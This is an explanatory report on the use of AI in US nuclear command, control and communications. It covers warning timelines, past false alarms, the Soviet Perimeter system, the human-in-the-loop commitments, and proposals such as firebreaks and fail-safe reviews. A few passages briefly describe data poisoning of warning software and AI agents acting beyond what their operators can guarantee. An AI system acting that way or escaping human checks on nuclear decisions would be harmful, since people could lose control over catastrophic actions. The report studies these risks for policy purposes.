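# US leadership on caution and research in military AI and nuclear risk reduction

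## How US nuclear command works, where AI could enter it, and what US policy says

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, communications links, procedures and people that the United States uses to detect a nuclear attack and to send the president's orders to the crews who would carry them out. Much of it dates from the Cold War. The Department of Defense is now replacing the system's analog equipment with digital networks, as artificial intelligence advances quickly and commanders across the armed forces adopt it. Since about 2021, officials, scholars and arms control groups have argued over how much AI belongs in nuclear command.

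Many people want the United States to lead the other nuclear powers by example, keeping AI out of the parts of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) where an error could contribute to nuclear war and funding research into the risks. Others think careful adoption would make such a war less likely. Some share the worry about AI but doubt that voluntary US restraint is the remedy, since the United States could later abandon it. The dispute depends on how a launch order comes about, which software might affect it, and what the US government has publicly promised.

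### From the first warning to the launch crew

If Russia fired a large number of intercontinental missiles at the United States, the country would have 15 to 30 minutes of warning, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), which works through a case of this kind from unclassified sources. Submarine-launched, regional and hypersonic missiles could leave only a few minutes.

Infrared satellites would probably detect an attack first, by picking up the heat of the rockets' exhaust soon after launch. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would detect the missiles some minutes later, as they climbed over the horizon. The delay matters because US procedure calls for evidence from independent kinds of sensor, which specialists call dual phenomenology, so that a fault in one kind is not mistaken for an attack. Hays adds that satellite data alone might still be enough for someone to wake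 the president.

People then have to judge what the sensors have picked up. US Space Command runs the satellites, the ground radars and the Missile Warning Center. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, also answers for the integrity of the whole warning system. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll told the Senate in 2025, before he took over STRATCOM, that he would use certification and end-to-end testing to prevent gaps between the two commands' work. In unclassified accounts, warning crews usually have two or three minutes to make a preliminary judgement.

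If the warning signs appear credible, officers convene a series of conference calls, each with its own script. They first assess the early data in a threat assessment conference. If the evidence grows stronger, they move to a missile attack conference, where they confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response. A final call covers sending orders. The calls link the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's National Military Command Center.

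Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and secure communications equipment, and the president keeps a card with codes that prove his identity. He can choose a prepared strike option or one that STRATCOM's planners have adapted to the crisis. It is uncertain how long he would have to decide. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) puts it at tens of minutes at best and perhaps much less. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide.

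Once the president has decided, the command center turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it simultaneously by satellite, radio, and aircraft that trail long wire antennas to reach submerged submarines at very low frequencies. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. No single person can complete the procedure, and most of the weapons also have an electronic lock that requires a separate code. Missiles in silos could launch within minutes of the order and cannot be recalled, but bombers can turn around. Submarines are hard to contact in wartime, though destroying them is even more difficult.

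How long a president has to decide depends as much on policy as on the speed of missiles. A president who wanted to use the silo-based missiles before Russian warheads destroyed them would have to decide before impact, but one prepared to wait could rely on the submarines. Hays explains that US officials are deliberately vague about whether they would launch on warning, launch after the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack. Software that saves two minutes is therefore very valuable if the policy is to launch on warning, but much less so if it is to ride out the attack.

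### False alarms and the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Warning systems have failed several times in peacetime. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers held a threat assessment conference, checked with the satellite and radar sites, found no sign of an attack, and did not proceed to a missile attack conference. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused American command screens to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before duty officers determined that no sensor had detected a launch.

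In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight after registering sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he had no radar data to confirm it either way. He reasoned in part that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

People on both sides of the AI debate cite these episodes. Better software might have caught the bad data sooner, but in each case a person caught it, either by checking a separate source of evidence or by knowing roughly what a real attack would look like.

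The Soviet Union also built the closest thing so far to an automated launch system. Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the leadership in Moscow. By most published accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then check for the flash, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, while other equipment tested whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the crew, but as far as historians can tell, their superiors rejected it. Russian officers have since indicated that the system still exists. Strategic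 Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, addressed the same fear by keeping an aircraft aloft around the clock with a senior officer and a battle staff who could take over if the command posts on the ground were destroyed.

### Where AI could enter

None of this equipment used AI in today's sense, but the field has long used automation. In the 1950s the Air Force processed radar data on large computers in its SAGE air defence network, and by the 1970s satellites were automatically separating missile plumes from background heat. Programmers wrote the rules for those machines, whereas machine learning, which is what most people now mean by AI, derives its rules from examples. This lets it handle far messier data, but even its makers often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are one type of machine learning.

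*Early warning* has drawn much of the attention. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to check. Another program might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with signatures on file, or flag readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such tools are directly relevant to the kind of failure Petrov faced. But Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that depends on political and military circumstances that may not be in the sensor data.

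*Intelligence analysis* starts well before any launch. Analysts search satellite images, intercepts and radar data for signs that another country is dispersing its missiles or raising its alert level, and machine learning can sort this material much faster than they can. It can also be used more aggressively, to track other countries' nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists such tracking among the destabilising applications of AI. A government that fears for its ability to retaliate may respond by building more weapons. In this debate, strategic stability means that no nuclear power sees a gain in striking first or in rapidly building up its forces.

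In *war planning*, AI would serve as decision support, meaning software that gathers, ranks or summarises information, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until 2025, said that if a president asked how to carry out a course of action, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, according to TWZ. Hays adds programs that would simulate how an adversary might react to each American move, and others that would estimate after an attack which forces and communication links had survived. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that a president with almost no time could end up choosing from a menu of strikes that an algorithm had drawn up. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, one of the main groups calling for limits.

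The officers who run the communications are interested in using AI for *network security and message routing*. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a 2025 panel that an operator cannot work out which of a hundred possible signal paths is fastest and free of enemy tampering, and that AI will have to do it. Software could also look for intruders in the networks and restore a link after jamming. On the same panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force described using AI for *maintenance*, to predict from past records which equipment is about to fail.

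*Delivery vehicles* could also carry AI. The usual example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo designed to cross an ocean without a crew. An intercontinental missile also flies by itself, but for half an hour and to a target that people chose beforehand. A vehicle that traveled for days and chose its own route, or even its own target, would put much more time and more machine decisions between the human decision to launch and the explosion.

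AI may also enter nuclear command through *conventional systems* that supply it with data. The Pentagon is building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services for conventional war and use AI to merge the data. Nuclear and conventional forces already share equipment. According to Hays, the satellites that would carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional traffic. Specialists call such sharing entanglement, and worry that an attack on one kind of force could look like an attack on the other. Sharing also complicates any promise about AI, because a limit on AI inside NC3 would not cover algorithms that process data before it reaches NC3. The main nuclear satellites have gone through certification, a strict and largely secret process by which engineers show that a system does exactly what it should. Newer networks of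 many small satellites have not, but their data may still contribute to nuclear warning.

These uses differ enormously in what a mistake would cost. Hays sorts a number of them into risk levels:

| Use of AI | What could go wrong | Level according to Hays |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance, equipment monitoring, training simulators | Little direct strategic effect | Low |
| Sorting and ranking information in command centres | Leaders get a skewed picture of events | Medium |
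| Rerouting of communications | A key decision-maker drops out of the conversation | Medium |
| Help with targeting and allocating forces | The software misreads an adversary's intent | Medium |
| Crisis advice at high speed | Officers under pressure treat a suggestion as an instruction | High |
| Threat assessment that drives a launch on warning | An opaque model shortens the time for human judgement | High |
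| Strikes without human authorisation or veto | Nuclear use that no person chose | High |

Whether a use of AI belongs in the middle or at the top of this table depends less on the software than on what people do with its output. A program that ranks intelligence reports is a convenience in normal times, but minutes into an apparent attack, its ranking could determine what the president hears about.

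Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, offers a different test. He considers an application less risky if the stakes are small, commercial firms are pursuing the same thing, a person has time to review the result, there is a clear standard for judging performance, and operators can isolate the system when it fails and limit the damage. Predicting when a radar component will wear out meets nearly all of these conditions. Judging whether a missile attack is real meets almost none of them, because it has no commercial equivalent, there is hardly any time for review, and engineers have no real examples on which to train or test the program, since no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

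### What the United States is known to do today

Public accounts differ on how prominent AI is in US nuclear work. In March 2026 STRATCOM's commander told a House committee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM’s mission", a statement Kimball quotes with some alarm. Three months later Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts who had written on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They wrote that the department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence and planning for operations in Iran. They also noted that some nuclear work was continuing, such as work on the cybersecurity of NC3.

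The two descriptions can both be accurate because STRATCOM's job is wider than nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a mission of deterring strategic attack, including serious non-nuclear attacks. Correll lists six responsibilities, including long-range conventional strike and managing military operations in the radio spectrum. The commander's 2026 statement refers to AI that analyses and interprets large streams of data. STRATCOM could depend on such tools every day without using any of them to relay or interpret satellite warnings for the president.

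Other evidence fits that reading. In his March 2025 written statement to Congress, Cotton still described AI adoption in the nuclear architecture as a gap to close. In January 2026, Hays found no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced plans in September 2026 for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence on missile threats, so that work is also at an early stage.

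The public record supports only a modest claim: AI is common in the work around US nuclear command, it is entering network defence, and officials want it in warning and planning. Governments guard the details closely, as Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, remarks in *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation with Schneider, so nobody outside the government can say how far AI adoption has gone.

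### The human-in-the-loop rule

American officials who want more AI in nuclear command nearly always add that a human will stay "in the loop", meaning a person must take part in informing and executing any decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is recent. In 2021, a congressional commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended restrictions on AI in nuclear employment decisions. That summer Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed that the government publicly rule out using AI for such decisions. He told Schneider that Pentagon colleagues found the idea odd and let it through mainly because they had more pressing concerns.

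The result was one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The sentence appears in a paragraph on unintended escalation and commits the United States, "in all cases", to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". The commitment continued under the next administration, with Cotton repeating the sentence almost word for word to the Senate in March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term.

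In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which sets rules for AI across the security agencies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, it sorts regulated uses into those that are prohibited, those that are high-impact and those that affect federal personnel. The prohibited list includes a nuclear clause, which PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise with protection* summarised as a ban on any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. The clause itself follows the 2022 review more closely than that summary does, barring agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use.

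It is doubtful that the framework is still binding. It grew out of an executive order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025, when he also told agencies to review policies made under it. Unless the current administration confirms the framework, it is better evidence of what the government thought in 2024 than of what it requires now.

In December 2024, Congress added its own statement of policy that takes a different approach, in Section 1638 of the annual defence act. It says AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and names three things to protect: how the weapons function, "the validation of communication from command authorities", and "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The statement focuses on how a decision is carried out and does not mention the information on which a president decides, where most of the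 proposed AI would be used.

The newest text is the US national report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Kimball quotes it, the United States promises to always keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This confirms to other governments that the Trump administration stands by the rule. The 2022 sentence covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, but the 2026 version omits those words. The new wording could equally broaden the rule, since it no longer exempts actions deemed uncritical, or loosen it, since one person anywhere in the process of informing the president would now seem to satisfy it. The drafters may have intended neither and simply shortened the sentence.

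Read literally, the executive branch's wording rules out an American version of Perimeter without a crew. Because it includes "informing", it also covers the warning and advice that precede a launch order, and it applies to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start. It does not keep AI out of NC3, and its drafters never meant it to. McGuire, who helped bring about the wording, calls the reading that it bans AI from NC3 "profoundly wrong". He expects AI throughout the system, with great benefit to early warning, and wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use the weapons. His explanation is narrower than the wording itself, which does not limit the human role to that decision.

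US policy is hard to apply to some specific systems, such as software that removes false missile tracks. An operator may never see a track the software discards, and that track could be a real missile. It is unclear whether discarding a track counts as an "action critical to informing" the president, which would require a human in the loop. If it does, it is also unclear whether that person must check every discarded track, a sample of them, or only the final picture. Checking every one would defeat the purpose of the software. The Pentagon has not published guidance detailed enough to answer these questions.

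Officers also differ in how they describe the human role. On the 2025 panel, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, reassured the public that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon. Neuman described humans checking that the data passing through the system are correct. TWZ sums up the officers' position as humans being in "or at least on" the loop. A person in the loop has to act before anything happens, while a person on the loop watches a process that runs by itself and can intervene. Gebara's description would still hold if every step before the president's decision ran without people.

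The vocabulary is no more settled abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what governments mean by "human in the loop", "human on the loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". An earlier SIPRI paper, *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), suggests that states should discuss exactly how much control they require and should set red lines.

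A sharper definition would still not settle how well the human judges. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, and Hays warns that nominal oversight often fails under time pressure and overload. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that AI can raise the risk of escalation whether or not people remain in the loop, for instance by working faster than they can supervise or by passing on errors they miss. Petrov was in the loop in 1983, but a more obedient officer in his place could have reported the same alarm as genuine.

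### What "US leadership" would consist of

One part of the proposals for American leadership is restraint that other nuclear powers may copy. The main example so far is the human-in-the-loop rule. Britain and France adopted versions of it in 2022, and China accepted a much shorter statement in a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024. Advocates now want more substantial commitments. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states build firebreaks, which are technical or procedural barriers that stop an AI output from leading to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. He would also keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems. Such restraint helps other countries only to the extent that they believe the US is practicing it, because outsiders cannot inspect American command software.

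The other activity is research that others could use. The Federation of American Scientists notes that several public studies examine how AI in NC3 might affect the strategic balance, while fewer examine the weaknesses of the AI systems themselves. It wants a framework for assessing those risks, and the United States is an obvious place to develop one because it has the largest AI companies and a long history of nuclear safety engineering. If American engineers published a sound method for testing a program that filters missile tracks, Chinese or Pakistani engineers could apply it to their own systems without trusting what Washington says about its intentions. They would also learn something about how such a program fails, which is one reason officials may prefer to keep the best of this work secret.

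## The case for American caution

People who argue for caution worry more about what leaders will believe when deciding whether to start a nuclear war, and how long they will have to decide, than about a computer making the decision. Hardly anyone in this debate expects the United States to hand that decision to a computer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to give up the decision, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, which notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

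Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has made this argument at length. He was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, though the Federation of American Scientists reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. But he thought AI was almost certain to enter the systems around NC3, where its influence would be harder to notice. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) told a Washington audience that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, shapes what commanders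 believe to be true, and increasingly acts on their behalf.

### How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

The case for caution begins with how long a president has to think. Software that processes sensor data faster ought to lengthen that time, but Kimball fears that the armed forces will use it to operate faster instead. He quotes the 2021 congressional commission on AI, which said that targeting data usually pass from a sensor, through a series of people, to a weapon. The commission expected AI to automate some of the stages in between. Each of those people slows the process down but might also notice a mistake. A rival that sees the United States speeding up also has a reason to do the same. If it does, neither side gains any time. A government could instead choose to use the saved minutes for deliberation, and advocates of caution want it to make that choice before it buys the software.

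Software also affects what leaders see. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, give the example of an algorithm trained to spot missiles being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more information, but the label "preparing to launch" presents a conclusion as though it were an observation, so the analyst may not realise there is anything left to judge. Options can be misleading in the same way. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that the responses an algorithm offers may omit the more creative ways out of a crisis.

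There are technical reasons to expect errors in these pictures. With no real nuclear attack to learn from, engineers have to train warning software on simulations. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, a fault known as overfitting. It might then mistake a conventional strike or a single demonstration explosion for the start of an all-out attack. An enemy could also cause errors by tampering with the training data, which specialists call data poisoning. The brief adds that a government might take risks because it wrongly believed it had poisoned a rival's data. Shanahan expects adversaries to try simpler methods too, such as fabricating recordings of political or military leaders during a crisis.

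Automation bias makes people less likely to catch errors of this kind. For example, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre point out that humans were in the loop both times but did not understand the highly automated system well enough to control it. They also doubt that anyone can watch a machine work correctly for hours and then spot the one occasion when it fails. Experiments on automation bias have had more mixed results, but these accidents show that trained crews can fail in this way.

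In 2025 Shanahan called large language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since, but his 2026 remarks suggest that improvement could make matters worse, because people place more undue confidence in more capable systems. He also warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The phrase seems to describe a commander who relies on AI for so much of his understanding that he has no independent way to check it.

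Two further parts of the argument, on the nuclear balance and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons, concern AI outside nuclear command. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) assess both separately from NC3 in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

Using AI to track other countries' nuclear forces could make a crisis more dangerous. Submarines and mobile missile launchers deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all, so some would survive to retaliate. If AI and better sensors could find them, their owner might fear losing them in a surprise attack. In a crisis, it could be tempted to use them early. In calmer times, it might build more of them or put more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning. The Arms Control Association expects mobile launchers on land to become vulnerable before submarines do. The sensors needed to detect submarines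 underwater are still immature, but swarms of reconnaissance drones, with software to sort the radar and satellite data, could start to reveal launchers' routes and routines fairly soon. Even one such drone, seen deep inside a country's airspace during a crisis, could look like preparation for an attack.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* connects this fear to the US military idea of "left of launch", which means stopping a missile before it leaves the ground. AI increasingly helps to predict launches and to identify what the United States could disable to prevent one. American planners can regard this as missile defence, but the country that owns the missiles has little reason to distinguish it from preparation for a first strike.

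The use of AI in conventional war could also lead to nuclear escalation. Planning software working from incomplete data might recommend bombing a communications centre that serves both the enemy's conventional and nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association argues that human staff would normally check a plan for such effects, but that this check could disappear if the planning and the weapons were both partly autonomous. Lin gives a similar case in which an AI has authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the side that loses them may think a nuclear attack is coming, even though no nuclear weapons system used AI. Kimball says in an editorial that India used AI-enabled autonomous weapons against nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he offers no evidence there, so it is safer to treat the claim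 as an allegation.

These dangers can build on one another. For example, a rival that fears losing its missiles might put them on higher alert. Software might then report the alert as preparation for an attack, leaving officers who have come to trust the software a few minutes to decide whether it is wrong. No one has seen this whole sequence happen, and Shanahan admits that no existing model or simulation can capture the full complexity of the nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

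He argues that this ignorance justifies the precautionary principle, which requires people who want to introduce a potentially catastrophic technology to show that it is safe. The possible losses are very unequal. If the United States waits several years and AI turns out to be reliable, it will have missed out on somewhat better warning in the meantime. If it adopts AI and the technology proves unreliable, it may have no chance to correct the mistake. This reasoning assumes that the existing system is tolerably safe without AI, which supporters of adoption dispute.

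### What the United States would rule out

The proposals agree most closely on automated launch. Depp and Scharre want the government to state explicitly that it will never build a "dead hand" like the Soviet Perimeter, or give any standing launch order that relies in part on an algorithm. They think current policy already forbids this, but a few American analysts have proposed such a system as an answer to hypersonic missiles and other new threats. Depp and Scharre would instead make US forces better able to survive an attack. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, sorts possible uses by how likely the technology is to fail and how it would affect strategic stability. It rates automated retaliatory launch as highly risky and recommends that states avoid it.

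Depp and Scharre would also keep nuclear weapons off any uncrewed vehicle that can return to base. Launching a nuclear missile is a decision to strike, but a government could send out a nuclear-armed drone just as a warning or to have it in position. The government would then depend on a radio link and onboard software to control the drone. The US military has lost drones before. In 2011 an RQ-170 stealth drone ended up in Iranian hands after its operators lost contact with it, and in 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver. The rule would affect the new B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons and is meant to be able to fly some missions without a crew. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that the B-21 would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre want that to become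 policy.

NTI favours a ban on fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems, but only until the technology is better understood and proven. Depp and Scharre's objection would still apply if the technology improved, because they hold that control over a nuclear weapon must be direct and physical until someone decides to use it.

There is much less agreement about software that helps people decide. NTI considers AI in decision support relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, although it wants more research first. Shanahan and Kimball see decision support as close to the centre of the problem. They differ partly because NTI asks whether a tool would work and how a rival would react to it, while Shanahan asks what happens when many tools that mostly work feed into one another. A program that summarises intelligence could pass NTI's test and still contribute to the false confidence he fears.

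Advocates of caution also disagree about targeting. Kimball would bar AI from choosing the targets in nuclear war plans because he thinks some choices are too grave for AI, however much time people have to review them. He is also wary of anything that makes the plans faster to produce. Lin thinks AI could be suitable for this work because planners have months to review the results before anyone relies on them. He worries about AI choosing targets in real time, when nobody could check the output. Kimball shares that concern and would also prohibit AI from "adaptive targeting", the selection of new targets after nuclear weapons have been used.

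### How officials would judge the remaining uses

Most possible uses of AI are riskier than word processing but less risky than an automated launch system, and no list could cover them all. Lin's six conditions for a less risky application, which include low stakes and time for review, are meant for these uses. An application that meets more of the conditions is generally easier to justify, but Lin warns against adding them up into a score because they measure different things.

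The conditions belong to one of his five principles, that each country can reduce the risk from its own use of AI without waiting for others. Another is that officials should judge AI together with the nuclear forces it serves. A false warning is more dangerous to a country with vulnerable silo-based missiles that it may feel it has to launch quickly, so software that is acceptable in one country could be reckless in another. The other three principles are that humans are still the most important element of nuclear command, that international limits on AI are unlikely because no one could verify them, and that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. For the last, he suggests software to help screen the people who handle nuclear weapons. The Pentagon must evaluate them continuously for signs of unreliability, such as debts or drug use, and software could flag cases for a person to examine.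 It could also help confirm identities at a secure door, for instance by recognising how someone walks.

Shanahan wants senior officials to trace the information that reaches a leader back to its sources and find out where AI is already influencing it. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more networks and sensors outside NC3 supply them with data. Officials would rank the possible effects of AI from the most likely to the most dangerous and show the results to the civilian and military leaders who would rely on the information. Shanahan would also require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure takes little effort and would address one danger, that a president might mistake a chatbot's guess for the considered view of the intelligence agencies. It becomes harder when an AI summary has passed through several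 reports before anyone uses it for nuclear planning.

Shanahan expects AI to be valuable and low in risk for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research, and he does not want to stop its adoption. He is much more worried about AI agents, programs that act on their own, because giving an agent a task is easier than guaranteeing what it will not do while carrying it out.

Depp and Scharre focus on the human-in-the-loop rule and what the Pentagon would have to add to make it usable. They want officials to decide how much of the underlying data a person must see, and whether someone may pass an algorithm's recommendation for a nuclear strike to the president without forming their own judgement. They also raise the possibility of a "dual algorithm" rule, modelled on the requirement for two kinds of sensor. Two AI systems, built differently and trained on different data, would have to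 agree before anyone relied on the result. They think clear rules would help the Pentagon adopt AI sooner where it is useful, because developers would know what standard to meet.

| Proposal | What it would rule out | What it would accept | What it needs from other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | AI authority to launch; further uses if studies find the combined effects too dangerous | Warhead design, weapon safety, research | Public statements and talks |
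| Depp and Scharre | Dead-hand systems; nuclear weapons on drones that can return | Early warning and other uses, under detailed guidance | Nothing at first; agreements later |
| NTI | Automated retaliation; fully autonomous nuclear weapons for now | Communications and decision support, after more research | National declarations and dialogue |
| Lin | Uses that meet few or none of his six conditions | Maintenance, advance planning, access control | Nothing |
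| Arms Control Association | Links between warning software and launch systems; AI in nuclear targeting | Little beyond what existing NC3 does | A joint commitment, preferably binding |

NTI has since moved closer to Shanahan's approach. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed country to carry out new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. In a fail-safe review, a government examines its weapons and command systems for ways a malfunction, mistake or intruder could lead to nuclear use.

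### Firebreaks

The Arms Control Association has gone furthest in proposing changes to the equipment. Its 2024 brief proposes keeping the systems that detect an attack separate from those that officials use to authorise and send a nuclear order. A person would have to translate the output of the first into an input for the second, so an error in the warning software would reach the second only if that person chose to pass it on.

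Kimball's 2026 version is stricter because the disconnection would be physical. Presumably, no cable or radio link could carry a signal from the warning software to the equipment that prepares and transmits launch orders. A software rule can fail, or an intruder can change it, but a computer cannot send a signal without a connection. The automated "tripwires" he also wants inside command systems are less robust, because they are software and engineers would have to foresee which actions to hold back for human approval.

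Public accounts suggest that the United States already has much of this separation, since the conference calls and the president's decision come between a warning and a coded order. A firebreak would therefore mostly preserve an existing arrangement while the Pentagon replaces the equipment. The 2024 brief similarly recommends that new NC3 systems keep the old ones' layers of human oversight and improve security and reliability, but leave out extra software functions that could fail in unfamiliar ways. This would be a real constraint, because extra functions are a large part of what officials want from modernisation.

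These ideas are still at an early stage. The Arms Control Association is developing them with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page describes earlier recommendations in this field as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to list specific policies and test them in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. They then plan to ask experts on other countries' nuclear operations whether the policies could work outside the United States. Until they publish the results, nobody can say how much delay a given firebreak would add or whether officers would find ways around it.

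### A false alarm with and without firebreaks

The false alarm of November 1979 can show what firebreaks would do. Suppose someone again loads training exercise data into the live warning system, but an AI program now combines all the satellite and radar readings into a single assessment.

Good exercise data contain everything a real attack would produce. The satellite and radar data therefore agree, and the program reports a large attack with high confidence. Lin believes that an AI given this task in 1979 would almost certainly have made the same mistake, because the only evidence against the attack lay outside the sensor data.

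Without firebreaks, the assessment goes straight to a planning program, which calculates what the incoming warheads would destroy and ranks the possible responses. The officers on the conference call all see the same picture on their screens. The president hears that two kinds of sensor have confirmed the attack, and he has perhaps ten minutes to choose from a short list of options. Humans are in the loop throughout, but all their information comes from one program that is processing data from an exercise.

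With firebreaks, the program can show its result to the warning crew but cannot send it anywhere. An officer has to decide what the result means and enter an assessment by hand on a separate network. She first telephones the radar and satellite sites, as officers did in 1979, and the crews there tell her they see nothing. No planning program has started to rank targets, because AI is barred from that work. The alarm ends before anyone needs to ask the president for a decision.

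The dual-algorithm rule would not have helped in this case, because it protects against a flaw in one program and the fault here was in the input data. Two programs with different designs would still have agreed if both were reading the same exercise data.

The telephone call stopped the alarm, and the firebreak only gave the officer a chance to make it. An anxious officer could have copied the program's conclusion onto the second network without calling anyone. If modernisation had replaced the crews at the radar sites, or given them the same combined picture, the officer who called would have had no independent source to ask. A firebreak therefore needs separate evidence on its human side, and people with the training and authority to disagree with the machine's conclusion.

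Firebreaks also have drawbacks. In a real attack, the manual step would use up a minute or two of a very short warning time. Nor do firebreaks prevent the opposite error, in which the software discards a real missile track.

### Whether a human in the loop is already enough

A defender of current policy could say that all this is unnecessary because the human-in-the-loop rule already covers both the information that reaches the president and the decision itself, and no American official proposes to break it.

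Lin answers with a hypothetical system in which AI alone does everything from processing the first satellite signal to making a confident recommendation to the president. A human still makes the decision, so on a narrow reading the system keeps the promise. But the president has only the information the AI supplied, and no way to judge whether it is reliable. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", even though they have no agreed definition, because they at least make officials ask what the human is there to do.

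The phrase "human in the loop" used to have a more demanding meaning. According to the Arms Control Association's 2024 brief, it meant that people verified and analysed the information from the command system, dealt with technical faults, and made the launch decision. Automation could take over the first two tasks and leave people only the third, and officials could still say that a human was in the loop.

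The rule also has little effect on AI outside nuclear command. It would not stop a program for conventional war from recommending a strike on a shared communications centre, and it would not ease a rival's fear that its own submarines are no longer hidden. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the rule necessary but "woefully insufficient". It reports on a July 2026 meeting at the Vatican, where Nobel laureates, AI company experts and nuclear specialists issued the Rome Declaration, calling on governments and AI developers to act now.

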